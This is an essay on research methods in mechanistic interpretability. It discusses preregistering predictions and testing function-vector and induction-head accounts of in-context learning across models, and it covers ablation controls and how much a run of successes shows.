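Nadaf had already measured three of the 12 tasks on two of the six models. He describes this pilot in an undated post that the moderators of LessWrong, an online forum, rejected. The accuracies that Nadaf reports there are close to the ranges he later predicted:

| Task | Pilot: Llama base, instruct | Later prediction for all models | Main study: Llama base, instruct |
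|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.57, 0.65 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.74, 0.87 |
| Capitalise | 0.00, 0.11 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.41, 0.73 |
| Reverse the sentiment | 0.02, 0.06 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.07, 0.14 |

Each range contains the pilot's result for the base model. Nadaf says the pilot motivated the larger study. If he wrote the ranges after the pilot, he was partly predicting that earlier measurements would repeat for these tasks. That is legitimate, and the preprint mentions the pilot and the failure of two of its three tasks. But the later version adds that he committed to the predictions "before any model runs", which can be true only of the new runs.

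The pilot also casts doubt on Nadaf's suggestion that capitalisation worked because networks of this size treat letter operations as patterns. He used the same two Llama models in the pilot, and steering the base version to capitalise words failed completely, so network size can't explain why it worked in the main study. One change was that Nadaf rewrote the prompt templates so that each contains a word for its task. This seems the likelier cause, given how much accuracy varied between templates within the main study. It is also an explanation formed after the results, but someone could test it by running both sets of templates on the same words.

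A pilot can be a good source of riskier predictions. In Nadaf's pilot, pairs of vectors that pointed in more similar directions worked *worse* on each other's templates, with a correlation of −0.57 for the base model. Nadaf found that the correlation came from mixing tasks. The vectors for the two failing tasks were similar to each other but had no effect, while the vectors for antonyms were less similar and worked. This explanation implies that the correlation should shrink once most of the tasks work. In the main study it did, to between −0.20 and +0.13 depending on the model. But Nadaf's list of forecasts covers only steering accuracy, so it does not include this implication.

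### The pattern that appeared in 3 of 72 cases

Nadaf also expected to find tasks that were readable with the *logit lens* but not steerable. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers, to see which tokens already rank highest. He called a task readable if the correct token was among the top ten for more than 10% of examples at some layer, and steerable if steering accuracy was above 10%. Only 3 of the 72 combinations of task and model fitted his expectation. Another 10 were steerable but not readable, which became the paper's main finding.

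Nadaf reports plainly that he was wrong, but it is hard to establish what he had predicted. In the abstract of the first version, he hypothesizes that steering fails because the information is absent, so the lens should fail too. In the introduction, he makes the opposite prediction, that the lens will succeed where steering fails. By Nadaf's count, steering failed in only 4 of the 72 combinations, and the lens succeeded in 3 of those. The count of 3 is low because steering seldom failed, so it is weak evidence of what the lens shows when steering does fail.

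The count also depends on what it means for steering to work. Nadaf's figures for the 72 cases match the accuracy of the best template, although he elsewhere defines success by the average over templates. Recalculating from his published accuracies, with his lens results unchanged, gives:

| Steering works if | Readable, not steerable | Steerable, not readable |
|---|---|---|
| The best template is above 0.10 (as published) | 3 | 10 |
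| The average over templates is above 0.10 | 8 | 9 |
| The average over templates is above 0.50 | 21 | 5 |

Part of the first column comes from the sentiment-reversal task, for which Nadaf measured readability differently. The lens only had to identify positive or negative correctly more than 10% of the time, which guessing would achieve. Without this task, the first column becomes 2, 5 and 15, so the balance still reverses at the strictest threshold. The lens figures are also best values, and averaging them would change the counts again.

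None of these thresholds is obviously the right one, but the conclusion that steering works where the lens fails to find the answer is much less secure if another reasonable choice would have reversed it. The choice of decoder also matters. In the later version, Nadaf trained small neural networks to read the answer from the activations, and they succeeded in 5 of the 10 cases where the lens had failed. A registration would have had to name the decoder, the threshold and the averaging rule, and state what each of the four possible combinations of results would mean.

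After the forecasts failed, Nadaf introduced an entry gate that admits a task to the later causal analysis of a model only if the task's average steering accuracy in that model is above 0.10. The gate is useful because activation patching needs a successful run to patch from, and the pilot had produced none for two of its tasks. Nadaf states that the failed forecasts motivated the gate, so readers can treat it as a disclosed revision. It was not part of the original test, and passing it doesn't turn a failed forecast into a success.

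The gate's threshold was a free choice too. In his post about the pilot, Nadaf recommended a minimum of 0.50 for a similar purpose. Based on his published averages, 62 of the 72 combinations pass at 0.10 and 45 pass at 0.50. Reporting the later results at both thresholds would show whether they depend on that choice.

### What dates a prediction

Nadaf calls his ranges preregistered, but neither version of the preprint cites a registry entry, a public commit or a file hash to date them. Some of his predictions missed, which lends the list some credibility, but the misses don't establish when he wrote the ranges, what he had seen by then or whether he changed any later.

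Researchers have several ways to date a record, and some are much stronger than others:

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public registry entry | The plan existed on a date that an outside organisation supplied, and later changes are visible | Whether the team had already run the experiment |
| Public commit, a saved change in a version-controlled repository | The exact text and how it changed | The true date, unless an outside service logged or archived the commit |
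| Hash of a local file | If the team published the hash, this exact file existed by then | The date, if the hash stayed private; whether there were other files |
| Peer-reviewed registered report | Reviewers read the plan, and a journal accepted it, before the reported data collection | Whether the team had tried the experiment privately |

A commit doesn't reliably show when a prediction was written. Its date comes from the author's computer, which the author can set to any day, and the author can rewrite a repository's history before making it public. The time at which a hosting service received the commit or a web archive copied the page is better evidence because the author doesn't control it.

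A hash is a short string computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. A team can write its prediction in a file, post the hash publicly and release the file later, when anyone can check that the two match. The prediction stays secret until then, which suits teams that worry about competitors. But a team could post ten hashes for ten different predictions and release only the file that turned out to be right. Nobody outside the team can verify the date of a hash that stays on the team's own computer or of a note in a private document.

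None of these records can prove that the team had not already seen the results. In psychology, collecting data usually means recruiting people, which takes time and leaves traces. An experiment on an open model may take less than an hour. Nadaf's study of trained decoders, with 1,272 small networks, took 58 minutes on a single graphics processor. A researcher could run such an experiment first and then register its result as a prediction.

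A registration is therefore more credible if it lists the data the team has already seen. Nadaf's registration would have listed the pilot accuracies for three tasks on two Llama models, and readers could then have scored the forecasts for the other nine tasks separately. The forecasts did no better on those nine, where every mean was still above its predicted range.

A public registry entry is the best choice for most experiments on open models because it takes little work and someone outside the team records the date. With a registered report, reviewers outside the team also criticize the plan while the team can still change it. That is worth the delay when the experiment is expensive or the claim is contested.

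### Two ledgers of predictions

In 2023, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner was recording predictions before seeing results, an early example of the practice in interpretability. Two studies from 2026 include much fuller records. Neither study concerns in-context learning, but researchers who study it could use the same methods.

In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied rules that small language models learn and then lose during training. After a prompt such as "Sue cried because", one of their models preferred "she" to "he" on 94% of test items early in training and on almost none by the end. They used how often the training text contains examples of a rule to predict whether a model would keep it. They committed each metric, threshold and prediction to version control before reading the data it applied to, and they released the frozen document.

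They scored each prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. These are four of them:

| Prediction | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Among public models, smaller ones lose the pronoun rule more completely | The order largely matched across five sizes (rank correlation 0.89) | Passed |
| Every model trained on web text ends up following the rule on less than half of the items | One model ended at 77% | Failed |
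| Changing every supporting pronoun after girls' names in the training text destroys the rule | It did in all three runs | Passed |
| Changing about two-thirds of them destroys it too | It did in all three runs, but in two of them unrelated abilities suffered | Unscoreable |

In the last row, the rule disappeared as Li and Sreedhar had predicted, but the edit also damaged unrelated abilities. They had decided beforehand that such an edit can't count for or against a prediction, since the damage might have caused the result. Researchers could use the same category to hide failed predictions if they chose its conditions after seeing the results.

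They applied the thresholds just as strictly to failures. One prediction about public models missed its threshold by 0.008, and they reported it as failed. Nadaf's forecast for capital cities missed by 0.017, and he labeled it partially confirmed. Fixed thresholds are harsh on near misses, but readers can see the size of each miss and decide how much it matters.

Li and Sreedhar predicted that changing more of the pronouns would weaken the rule further, and all four conditions, including the unedited text, fell in the predicted order. They caution that this would happen by chance once in 24 times. An ablation study that predicts only the order of a few conditions can also succeed by luck, and predicting the sizes of the effects would make that much less likely.

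Zhu studies model merging, in which researchers combine two separately trained skills by adding both sets of weight changes to one base model. Merged models sometimes fail at both skills, and researchers often attribute this to interference, the part of the merged model's activations that isn't the sum of the two separate effects. Zhu froze each of 81 predictions in a versioned log before collecting the data for it, and reports that two of his three main expectations failed. For example, he expected one measure of interference to vary less than twofold between conditions, but it varied 3.4-fold.

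He also set thresholds for how much a failed merge should recover if he removed the interference entirely. The merge met none of them. Because he had already defined what would count as a repair, this result supports the conclusion that interference of this kind accompanies the collapse without causing it, at least in the models he tested.

Zhu also separates fitted results from tested ones. He derived a simple model of how the effect of removing interference depends on the amount removed. He writes that this model "retro-dicts" the curve he had measured, and reports separately that it passed a preregistered test of how the effect scales. A paper on in-context learning could make the same distinction by labeling each result with one word.

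With 81 predictions, some will come true even if the theory is wrong, so readers need to see how every one turned out. It also helps to name beforehand the two or three predictions whose failure would make the team abandon the theory, because a long list of safe successes can otherwise distract from one important failure.

When researchers record their confidence in each prediction, as Zhu did, readers can also check whether that confidence was justified. If a researcher gives ten predictions an 80% chance each, about eight should come true. If only four do, the researcher understands the model less well than the 80% estimates suggested, even if those four are the most interesting.

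### Changing the plan

Registered plans sometimes need to change. Suppose the team that plans to ablate head 3 registers a test on 200 prompts, then finds in a trial on ten spare prompts that the model splits some labels into two tokens, of which the team's metric would count only the first. The team can fix the metric and add a dated amendment before it runs the 200 prompts. The prediction still counts as made in advance, because the team had seen no result that the change could favour.

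Changing the plan after the main run is different. Suppose the team's registered prediction required copying to drop by at least 15 points, and it dropped by 12. The team then notices that the label appears twice in 60 of the prompts, and that the drop is 16 points without them. There may be a good reason to exclude those prompts, but the team looked for one only because the result was disappointing. It should report the registered test as failed, give the 16 points as an exploratory result, and register the new exclusion for a test on another set of prompts.

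Li and Sreedhar follow a similar rule. They date every later change, mark analyses they thought of afterwards and give those analyses no score. For instance, they label their account of which part of the network carries the pronoun rule as exploratory, even though it agrees with the predictions that passed.

An amendment can also be fitted to early results before anyone has seen the final data. If a pilot on one model produces a drop of 16 points and the team then lowers its threshold from 20 to 15, the new threshold is partly fitted to the pilot. The amendment should report the pilot result next to the new threshold, so that readers can tell how much of the prediction was already known. The team can also remove most of the doubt about what it had seen by registering the prediction for a model that has not yet been released.

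## Testing the account on models it was not built from

Even if a team registers its prediction for an unreleased model, what a success shows depends on how that model differs from the old ones. Suppose the team that studied head 3 wants to know whether label copying works the same way elsewhere. It could test its account at any of five levels:

| What is new | What a success rules out | What could still explain the result |
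|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A fluke of the original prompts | Something peculiar to this one model |
| Random seed | An accident of the model's starting weights | The size, training data or design |
| Size | Something peculiar to one size | The family's shared data and training recipe |
| Family | Something peculiar to one developer's recipe | Data and design choices that most developers share |
| Architecture | A side effect of the standard transformer design | Training data that both designs share |

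A random seed determines the random parts of training, such as the starting weights. A model family is a group of models from one developer or training recipe that usually share most of their training data.

A failure is stronger evidence against the account when the new model is more like the original. If the team trains a copy from another seed and finds nothing in it that corresponds to head 3, the account probably describes an accident of one training run. If the account fails only in a new architecture, it may still be right about ordinary transformers.

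New sizes of a model are easier to find than new families, but they make a weaker test. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compared several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 and EleutherAI's Pythia. The models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name, here "Mary". Sun and Toneva altered parts of each model that don't contribute to this task, to make variants that should solve it in the same way. They checked whether a model's activations were closer to those of its own variants or to those of another model. Their score is 0 if the variants are always closer and 1 if neither is closer overall. It averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Other researchers had already mapped the circuits and found the same division. An account of this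 task could therefore succeed on five sizes of Pythia and still describe a mechanism that GPT-2 doesn't use.

### What should carry over

The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so nobody should expect head 3 of layer 14 to copy labels in another model, even one trained on the same data. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which components of different models can correspond. For label copying, they would give claims like these:

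| Correspondence | Claim about a new model |
|---|---|
| Function | Some head copies labels from the prompt |
| Position | The head lies about halfway through the network |
| Development | It appears after about 2 billion tokens of training |
| Relation | It relies on an earlier head that marks where labels occur |
| Configuration | Its weights have a similar geometric arrangement |

Trott treats shared function as the minimum for calling two components the same; other similarities between them can hold or fail separately. He looked for heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds per size. The heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes, though somewhat earlier and more strongly in the larger models. Their location was less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed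 in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, so a prediction that named the layer would have failed for some of them.

Trott identified these heads only by where they attend and didn't test what they contribute to the output. His results are evidence about the heads' timing and position, but don't establish that they have the same function. The models were also trained on the same data, which may partly explain why their timing agreed.

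Effect size is not on Trott's list, but it often matters most. A new model may have a label-copying head at the expected depth, yet ablating it may lower copying by only 2 points, compared with 30 in the original. In that case, the explanation of the behaviour has not carried over even though the component has. A registration for a new model should therefore give the rule for finding the head and the effect size the team expects.

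### Induction heads in twelve other models

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues hypothesized, based on mostly correlational evidence, that induction heads do most of the in-context learning in large models. Yin and Steinhardt tested this three years later on seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. These models have between 70 million and 7 billion weights, and none was among the 34 models in the earlier study.

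They gave every head an induction score, based on its attention in the behavioural test on repeated random tokens, and a function-vector score, based on Todd and colleagues' patching method. They counted the top 2% of heads on each score as induction heads and function-vector heads, respectively.

In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15%. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads, so that overlap is one to three heads. In the smallest model, which has 48 heads, the top 2% is a single head, so a lack of overlap means little.

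However, the scores were correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores can therefore also remove some that carry function vectors. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated between 1 and 20% of the heads without accounting for this overlap, removing either kind lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. The two effects became more alike as they ablated more heads, partly because the two sets shared more heads.

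They then ablated each kind "with exclusion". When removing induction heads, they skipped any that were also in the top 2% of function-vector heads and removed the next induction heads on the list instead. They did the reverse when removing function-vector heads. Suppose, for example, that removing the top 20 induction heads lowers accuracy from 60% to 45%, and three of the 20 are also function-vector heads. If accuracy is 57% when those three are kept and the next three on the list are removed instead, then most of the 15-point drop came from the shared heads.

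Yin and Steinhardt found that in models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads with exclusion did about as little damage to few-shot accuracy as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads with exclusion still lowered accuracy substantially. The gap widened with model size. In the 70-million-weight model the two kinds of head mattered about equally, so a study of only the smallest models would have missed the difference.

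The exclusion covers only the top 2% of heads, so the two sets could still share many heads when Yin and Steinhardt removed 20%. Shared heads would narrow the gap between the two ablations, so they can't explain it.

A better reply from defenders of the 2022 hypothesis is that repeated random tokens test for literal copying, whereas Olsson and colleagues proposed that heads in large models match *similar* tokens. Such heads might score low for induction and high for function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt's observations of training give this some support. In the Pythia models, induction heads emerged at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction. They conjecture that induction may be an early stage of the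 function-vector mechanism. But if defenders counted every head that helps with few-shot tasks as a looser kind of induction head, no ablation could contradict them. They would need to test heads separately for approximate matching before ablating them.

The hypothesis was public long before these experiments, so nobody could have fitted it to their results. It still falls short of a dated prediction, because Olsson and colleagues did not set a pass criterion for few-shot accuracy or say how large a share of the effect would count as "most".

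### Why the verdict depends on the measure

Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis did better on the measure they used, the token-loss difference. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models. In models with fewer than 160 million weights, neither kind mattered much more than random heads. A larger effect than that of function-vector heads does not establish that induction heads produce most of the improvement.

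The measures can disagree because the token-loss difference compares two points in a text. Damage that raises the loss equally at both points leaves it unchanged, as these invented figures show:

| Heads removed | Extra loss at token 50 | Extra loss at token 500 | Fall in the token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Induction heads | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

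Here the function-vector heads matter more for predicting the 500th token, yet only the induction heads affect the score.

Something similar happens in real models. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a 3-billion-weight design on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was a standard transformer with 36 layers. The second was "grown" from four layers to 36 by repeatedly duplicating the middle four. The third was "looped", using one block of eight layers twice in each pass, so it had fewer weights.

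Kapl and colleagues followed Yin and Steinhardt's ablation method and found the same split in all three models. Removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, while removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. They also measured the extra loss at each position after removing 9% of the heads. Beyond the first tokens, the extra loss from removing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while that from removing induction heads kept growing. In the standard model, removing function-vector heads still added more loss at late tokens, even though removing induction heads had a larger effect on the token-loss difference.

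Few-shot performance rose during training, but the token-loss difference fell because the models improved more on early tokens than on late ones. Anyone who used only the token-loss difference would have concluded that the models were getting worse at in-context learning.

The split therefore went in the same direction in two new architectures, but with different effect sizes. When Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the induction heads, few-shot performance fell further in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. In the grown model, 10 of the 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers, so the way a model gets its depth can change how much it relies on a mechanism. Kapl and colleagues trained each version only once, so another seed might change the size of these differences. Because they reused Yin and Steinhardt's method, any flaw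 in it could affect both studies.

### Function vectors in 36 models

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested function vectors much more widely, on 36 models from 14 families with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. They used 11 tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation. They added each vector to prompts without examples and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy on prompts with five examples. They also tested task vectors. The table shows the share of model-task pairs in which a vector restored at least a given part of the five-example accuracy:

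| Method | 50% restored | 75% restored | 90% restored | All restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The first row shows how often the original method works on other models. Its default settings stay close to those of Todd and colleagues, with strength 1 and one of two numbers of heads, though da Silva and colleagues still chose the best layer. The second row shows how often any setting works when they try eight numbers of heads and eight strengths at every layer, which is 2,048 settings in a model with 32 layers. They kept the highest accuracy on only 50 test words, so this row probably overstates how well the vectors work. Its failures are stronger evidence, because a vector that fails at every setting is unlikely to have failed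 by chance.

The idea that a few heads carry the task also held in some cases but not others. In GPT-J, performance levelled off after about 10 heads. In one Mistral model, the vector for capital cities had little effect until da Silva and colleagues built it from 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. Translation from English usually needed more heads than translation into English.

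They compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes, types of attention and other design features, and found none that explained where the vectors worked. Nadaf's results for capital cities also varied widely between models. Nobody can yet reliably predict from a model's design whether its function vectors will work, so success in one new model family is weak evidence that they will work in the next.

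These failures are consistent with Yin and Steinhardt's results, because ablation tests whether a model uses the heads, while adding a vector tests whether their combined output is enough to produce the behaviour. Yin and Steinhardt also added function vectors, which restored most of the lost accuracy in every model except Pythia 2.8B. But they added the vectors to prompts with shuffled examples, which still show what an answer should look like, whereas Da Silva and colleagues used prompts with no examples.

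### Fixing the criterion before testing

Bugaud proposes a procedure called Predict–Intervene–Validate in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*. Researchers first register a prediction and test it on new models. They then intervene on the mechanism, and finally check whether the claim holds under changed conditions without adjusting any settings. He demonstrates the procedure on Elman networks, which are simple recurrent networks that read a sequence one item at a time and are much older than transformers.

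Bugaud registered his test before generating the data, then applied it to 300 newly trained networks. Of the networks the test picked out, 97.8% were correct, and it picked out 92.0% of those it should have. He reports that 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their preregistered thresholds, so the thresholds were capable of rejecting a claim. But if all 15 had been false and each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, two or more would have passed about 17% of the time. The result on 300 new networks is much stronger evidence than the survival of two hypotheses.

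Few studies of language models could test 300 newly trained networks, because language models cost far more to train than Bugaud's networks. But his networks were all of one kind, so his study supports a claim only about Elman networks trained in a similar way. It can't show whether a mechanism found in Llama also exists in Qwen.

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) set their criteria in advance for much larger models. They studied calculations in which a model gets one plus or minus sign wrong and everything else right. They tested one model from each of the Gemma, Mistral, Phi, Llama and Qwen families, with 14 to 72 billion weights, on two tasks, determinants and integration by parts. They used 1,000 cases to identify the layers that write the sign, build a steering direction and set pass thresholds. They then recorded six predictions per model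 in version control before scoring another 2,253 cases. Of the 29 predictions they scored, 23 passed.

The test ran 2,253 new cases on the same five models, so it tested the account only on new prompts. The 23 passes include correct predictions that steering would fail on Phi-4, where it reversed only about 4% of wrong minus signs on each task, compared with up to 93% in the other models. Agarwal and colleagues made those predictions after studying other cases from Phi-4 itself. A team that had studied only the other four models might well have expected steering to work on Phi-4 too. In all five models, most of the sign errors took shape in the last quarter of the layers, but the effect of intervening there did not carry over to Phi-4.

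Agarwal and colleagues offer an explanation that others could test on new models. In some models, the layers always push towards minus, and in others they strengthen whichever sign the model has already chosen. Steering should work on the first type and fail on the second. Their own results already cast doubt on this. In integration by parts, steering reversed 81% of the wrong minus signs in Llama, their clearest example of the second type, but 37% in Qwen, whose layers push most consistently towards minus.

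### How much a run of successes shows

Suppose an account is true of a share p of all models, and a team tests k models drawn independently at random. The chance that it succeeds in all of them is pᵏ. The one-sided 95% lower bound on p is the value at which this chance is only 5%:

pᵏ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/k)

| Successes in k out of k models | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
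| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

Three successes out of three are therefore compatible with an account that fails in 63% of models. A team using this method would need 59 successes and no failures to show that an account holds in at least 95% of models.

The calculation also depends on how many of the models are independent. Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot accuracy in all 12 of their models. If the 12 were independent, the lower bound would be 78%. But they come from three families, and if models within a family always agreed, there would be only three independent results and the bound would be 37%.

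Model families aren't fully independent either. Developers train on many of the same web pages, use similar versions of the transformer, and sometimes train one model on the outputs of another. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some shared cause gives three families the same result, and otherwise their results are independent. If p is the chance that the account succeeds on any one family, the chance of three successes is 0.5p + 0.5p³, which is 5% when p is about 10%. Three successes out of three therefore give a lower bound on p of about 10%, compared with 37% if the families were independent.

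Even this bound assumes that the team drew its models at random. Trott points out that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, since most were built for particular research or commercial interests. The bound is useful as a warning about testing on small numbers of models, but it is a poor guide to how an account will do on models that nobody has built yet.

Choosing which families to report after seeing the results weakens the test further. Suppose an account holds in half of all families. If a team names three families in advance, the chance that the account holds in all three is 12.5%. If the team tests six and reports only three where the account held, its chance of being able to claim three out of three rises to about 66%. This can happen without dishonesty, because the team might drop a model for having noisy vectors or low accuracy, and those could be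 signs that the account fails there.

The remedy is to register a rule for choosing the models, such as the newest open model with 5 to 10 billion weights from each of ten named developers on a given date. The team then reports all ten results, including any model it could not run. The list should also include model families that are likely to contradict the account. Bigelow and colleagues found no clear steering effect in a small Phi-4 model, and Agarwal and colleagues could barely steer a larger one. Leaving Phi off the list would therefore make a claim about steering much easier to confirm.

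## Intervention tests: when an ablation or a patch can refute the account

An ablation is stronger evidence than a correlation because it can show that removing a head caused copying to fall. But researchers can still fit the result by changing which heads they remove until the ablation works. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, looked for the heads that Pythia 410M needs for induction, using sequences in which a random pair A B appears once and A later returns. Removing six heads lowered the share of correct answers from 3.7% to 2.1%, and removing a second selection lowered it to 0.85%. Xu then removed all 11 heads that gave the correct position at least 50 times the attention it would get under uniform attention, and the model got nothing right. Since Xu had changed the selection until it worked, this result could hardly have counted against the account. Xu later applied the same threshold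 of 50 to three larger models, where it could have failed.

Knowing that a component has a causal effect also doesn't tell us how it produces that effect. Cutting a radio's power cable stops the music, but the cable doesn't decode the signal. Similarly, head 3 could matter for label copying without copying labels itself, so the team needs to predict a set of results that only a copying head would be likely to produce.

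### What the test has to include

For head 3, the team could fix the following before the main run:

| What to fix | Entry for head 3 | Explanation it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Separate data for choosing the head | Find the head on 400 prompts and ablate it on 200 others | The head looked best by luck |
| Direction and size | Copying falls by at least 15 points | Almost any damage lowers copying a little |
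| Matched controls | Ablating any other head in layer 14 lowers copying by at most 5 points | Any head in that layer would do |
| A behaviour that should not change | Accuracy on queries whose answer isn't in the prompt stays within 3 points | The model does everything worse |
| Graded dose | Halving the head's output has between a quarter and three-quarters of the effect of removing it | Complete removal puts the model in a state it never normally reaches |

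A control should match the real intervention in everything except the proposed mechanism. An ablation control should remove the same number of other heads from the same layers, and a steering control should add a different vector of the same length.

*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) applied most of these safeguards to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, the model had to find the next or previous item among the numbers 0 to 15 or the letters a to p. Shan took the model's activations for "previous" on one number, subtracted those for "next", and added the difference to the activations for "next" on a letter. If the difference carries the operation, then when the task is to give the letter after i, the model's output will shift from j towards h.

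Shan specified 36 such transfers in advance, chose the layers on one set of inputs, and opened a second set only after that choice was final. To pass, each transfer had to beat 32 random directions of the same length and the difference for a wrong operation, and patches designed to change nothing had to have no effect. Five transfers passed on the first set and three on the second, but only one passed on both. Most of the others never reached the test because the model made too many errors on the underlying tasks. Shan repeated the successful transfer with different software and got the same numbers, which makes a programming error less likely but doesn't show that the result holds for another model.

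### One induction head against 24 random heads

In *Reading Without a Reader* (July 2026), Saldaña Ulloa set the output of the top induction head to zero in each of eight small models and measured the change in a score for completing copied sequences. He chose the head by its attention. He did the same with 24 random heads, one at a time, and with the MLP block in the induction head's layer. In the table, positive figures mean damage, and z is how many standard deviations the induction head's damage is above the average for the random heads.

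| Model | Damage from removing the head | Damage from removing the MLP block | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 | −0.06 | 0.12 | −1.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| OPT-125M | 0.47 | 0.14 | 9.6 |
| OPT-350M | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 1.41 | 2.16 | 0.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 1.65 | 0.65 | 4.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.09 | −0.27 | 2.1 |

The damage from removing an induction head means little unless it is compared with the damage from removing random heads. Removing the induction head did almost the same damage in DistilGPT-2 as in Pythia-410M. In Pythia-410M, this was more than the damage from removing any of the 24 random heads, but in DistilGPT-2 it was slightly less than the average for random heads. In Pythia-70M, the damage was 15 times as large as in Pythia-410M, but less than one standard deviation above the average for random heads.

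The p-value comes from ranking the 25 heads by damage. If the induction head were no different from the others, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking:

p = (1 + number of random heads that do at least as much damage) / (1 + 24)

The 1 stands for the induction head itself. If no random head does as much damage, p is 1/25, or 0.04, the smallest possible value. OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M all reached this minimum, so z-scores of 9.6 and 2.1 have the same p-value.

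The ranking is a fair test only because Saldaña Ulloa chose the head by its attention. If he had instead picked the head whose removal did the most damage, that head would have ranked first by definition, even in a model where no head had a special role.

Testing eight models also raises the chance of a lucky result. With a 4% chance in each, at least one would reach the minimum about 28% of the time, and Saldaña Ulloa applies no correction for this. The simplest correction would require a p-value of 0.00625 or less in each model. Reaching that threshold takes at least 159 random heads, but five of the eight models have 144 heads or fewer in total. The three successes are more convincing together. If the models were independent, three or more of the eight would reach the minimum by luck only about 0.3% of the time, but the eight come from just three families, so they may not be independent.

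This is fairly good evidence that the top induction head matters in some small models. Removing it never lowered a model's score by more than about 12%, so this is no evidence that the head accounts for most of a model's performance.

Saldaña Ulloa doesn't explain why the effect is weak in the GPT-2 models. Their top induction heads have attention scores of 0.94 to 0.96, similar to those in most of the other models. Other induction heads may take over when one is removed. This explanation comes after the result, but researchers could test it by removing the top five induction heads together. If it is right, that should do much more damage than removing five random heads from the same layers.

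The GPT-2 design is probably not the whole reason. Xu studied another model of that design, trained on different text. It completed 16.1% of the induction sequences correctly, and removing any one of three induction heads lowered this by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Removing the MLP block did more damage than removing the head in five of the eight models, including all three GPT-2 models. This doesn't refute the induction-head account, because copying needs many parts of the model. An MLP block also has about 24 times as many weights as a head in a standard 12-head layer. But the result shows that a drop in copying is weak evidence of what a component does. Saldaña Ulloa accordingly claims only that induction circuits play a causal role in in-context learning, not that attention matters more than the MLP blocks. In the three models where removing the induction head did more damage than removing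 any of the random heads, it also did more damage than removing the MLP block. Removing MLP blocks from other layers would show whether the MLP figures are unusual.

He also measured a behaviour unrelated to copying. Pythia-160M predicts impossible letter strings less well than real words. The gap was 4.32 bits per byte before he removed the induction head and 4.36 after, so the damage seems specific to copying. However, removing a random head changed the gap by only 0.001. If no single head affects the gap much, the small change after removing the induction head is weak evidence that the damage was specific.

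### Removing groups of heads

The two-head circuit has a consequence that a general claim about induction heads lacks. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads, so removing the previous-token heads should stop induction even though they don't look for repeated tokens. Olsson and colleagues' ablations could not show this, because they left later heads' attention unchanged. Xu removed the heads' whole output in three larger models and measured accuracy on 2,000 sequences:

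| Model | Intact | Induction heads removed | Previous-token heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.25% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.00% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

All three models lost nearly all of their accuracy, as the circuit implies, but the intact models did the task too poorly for this to be a good test of copying. OLMo 1B completed only 20 of the 2,000 sequences correctly when intact, so no ablation could lower its accuracy by more than one percentage point.

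The random controls have problems too. Xu describes them as matched by layer and number of heads, but reports identical figures for the two comparisons. The induction groups have three or four heads and the previous-token groups have eight or nine, so one random group can't match both, and at least one comparison probably lacks a matched control. In OLMoE, removing random heads eliminated 3.5 of the 4.8 points. Xu suggests that the layers concerned contain many similar heads, which is plausible but was not a prediction.

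A single random group can also be misleading. In a related test on Pythia 1B, Xu removed 11 induction heads, which lowered accuracy to zero, and compared this with removing each of nine random groups of heads. Accuracy after removing a random group ranged from 0.65% to 36%, and Xu could not explain the highest figure. Removing the induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing any random group, but with nine random groups the smallest possible p-value is 1/10.

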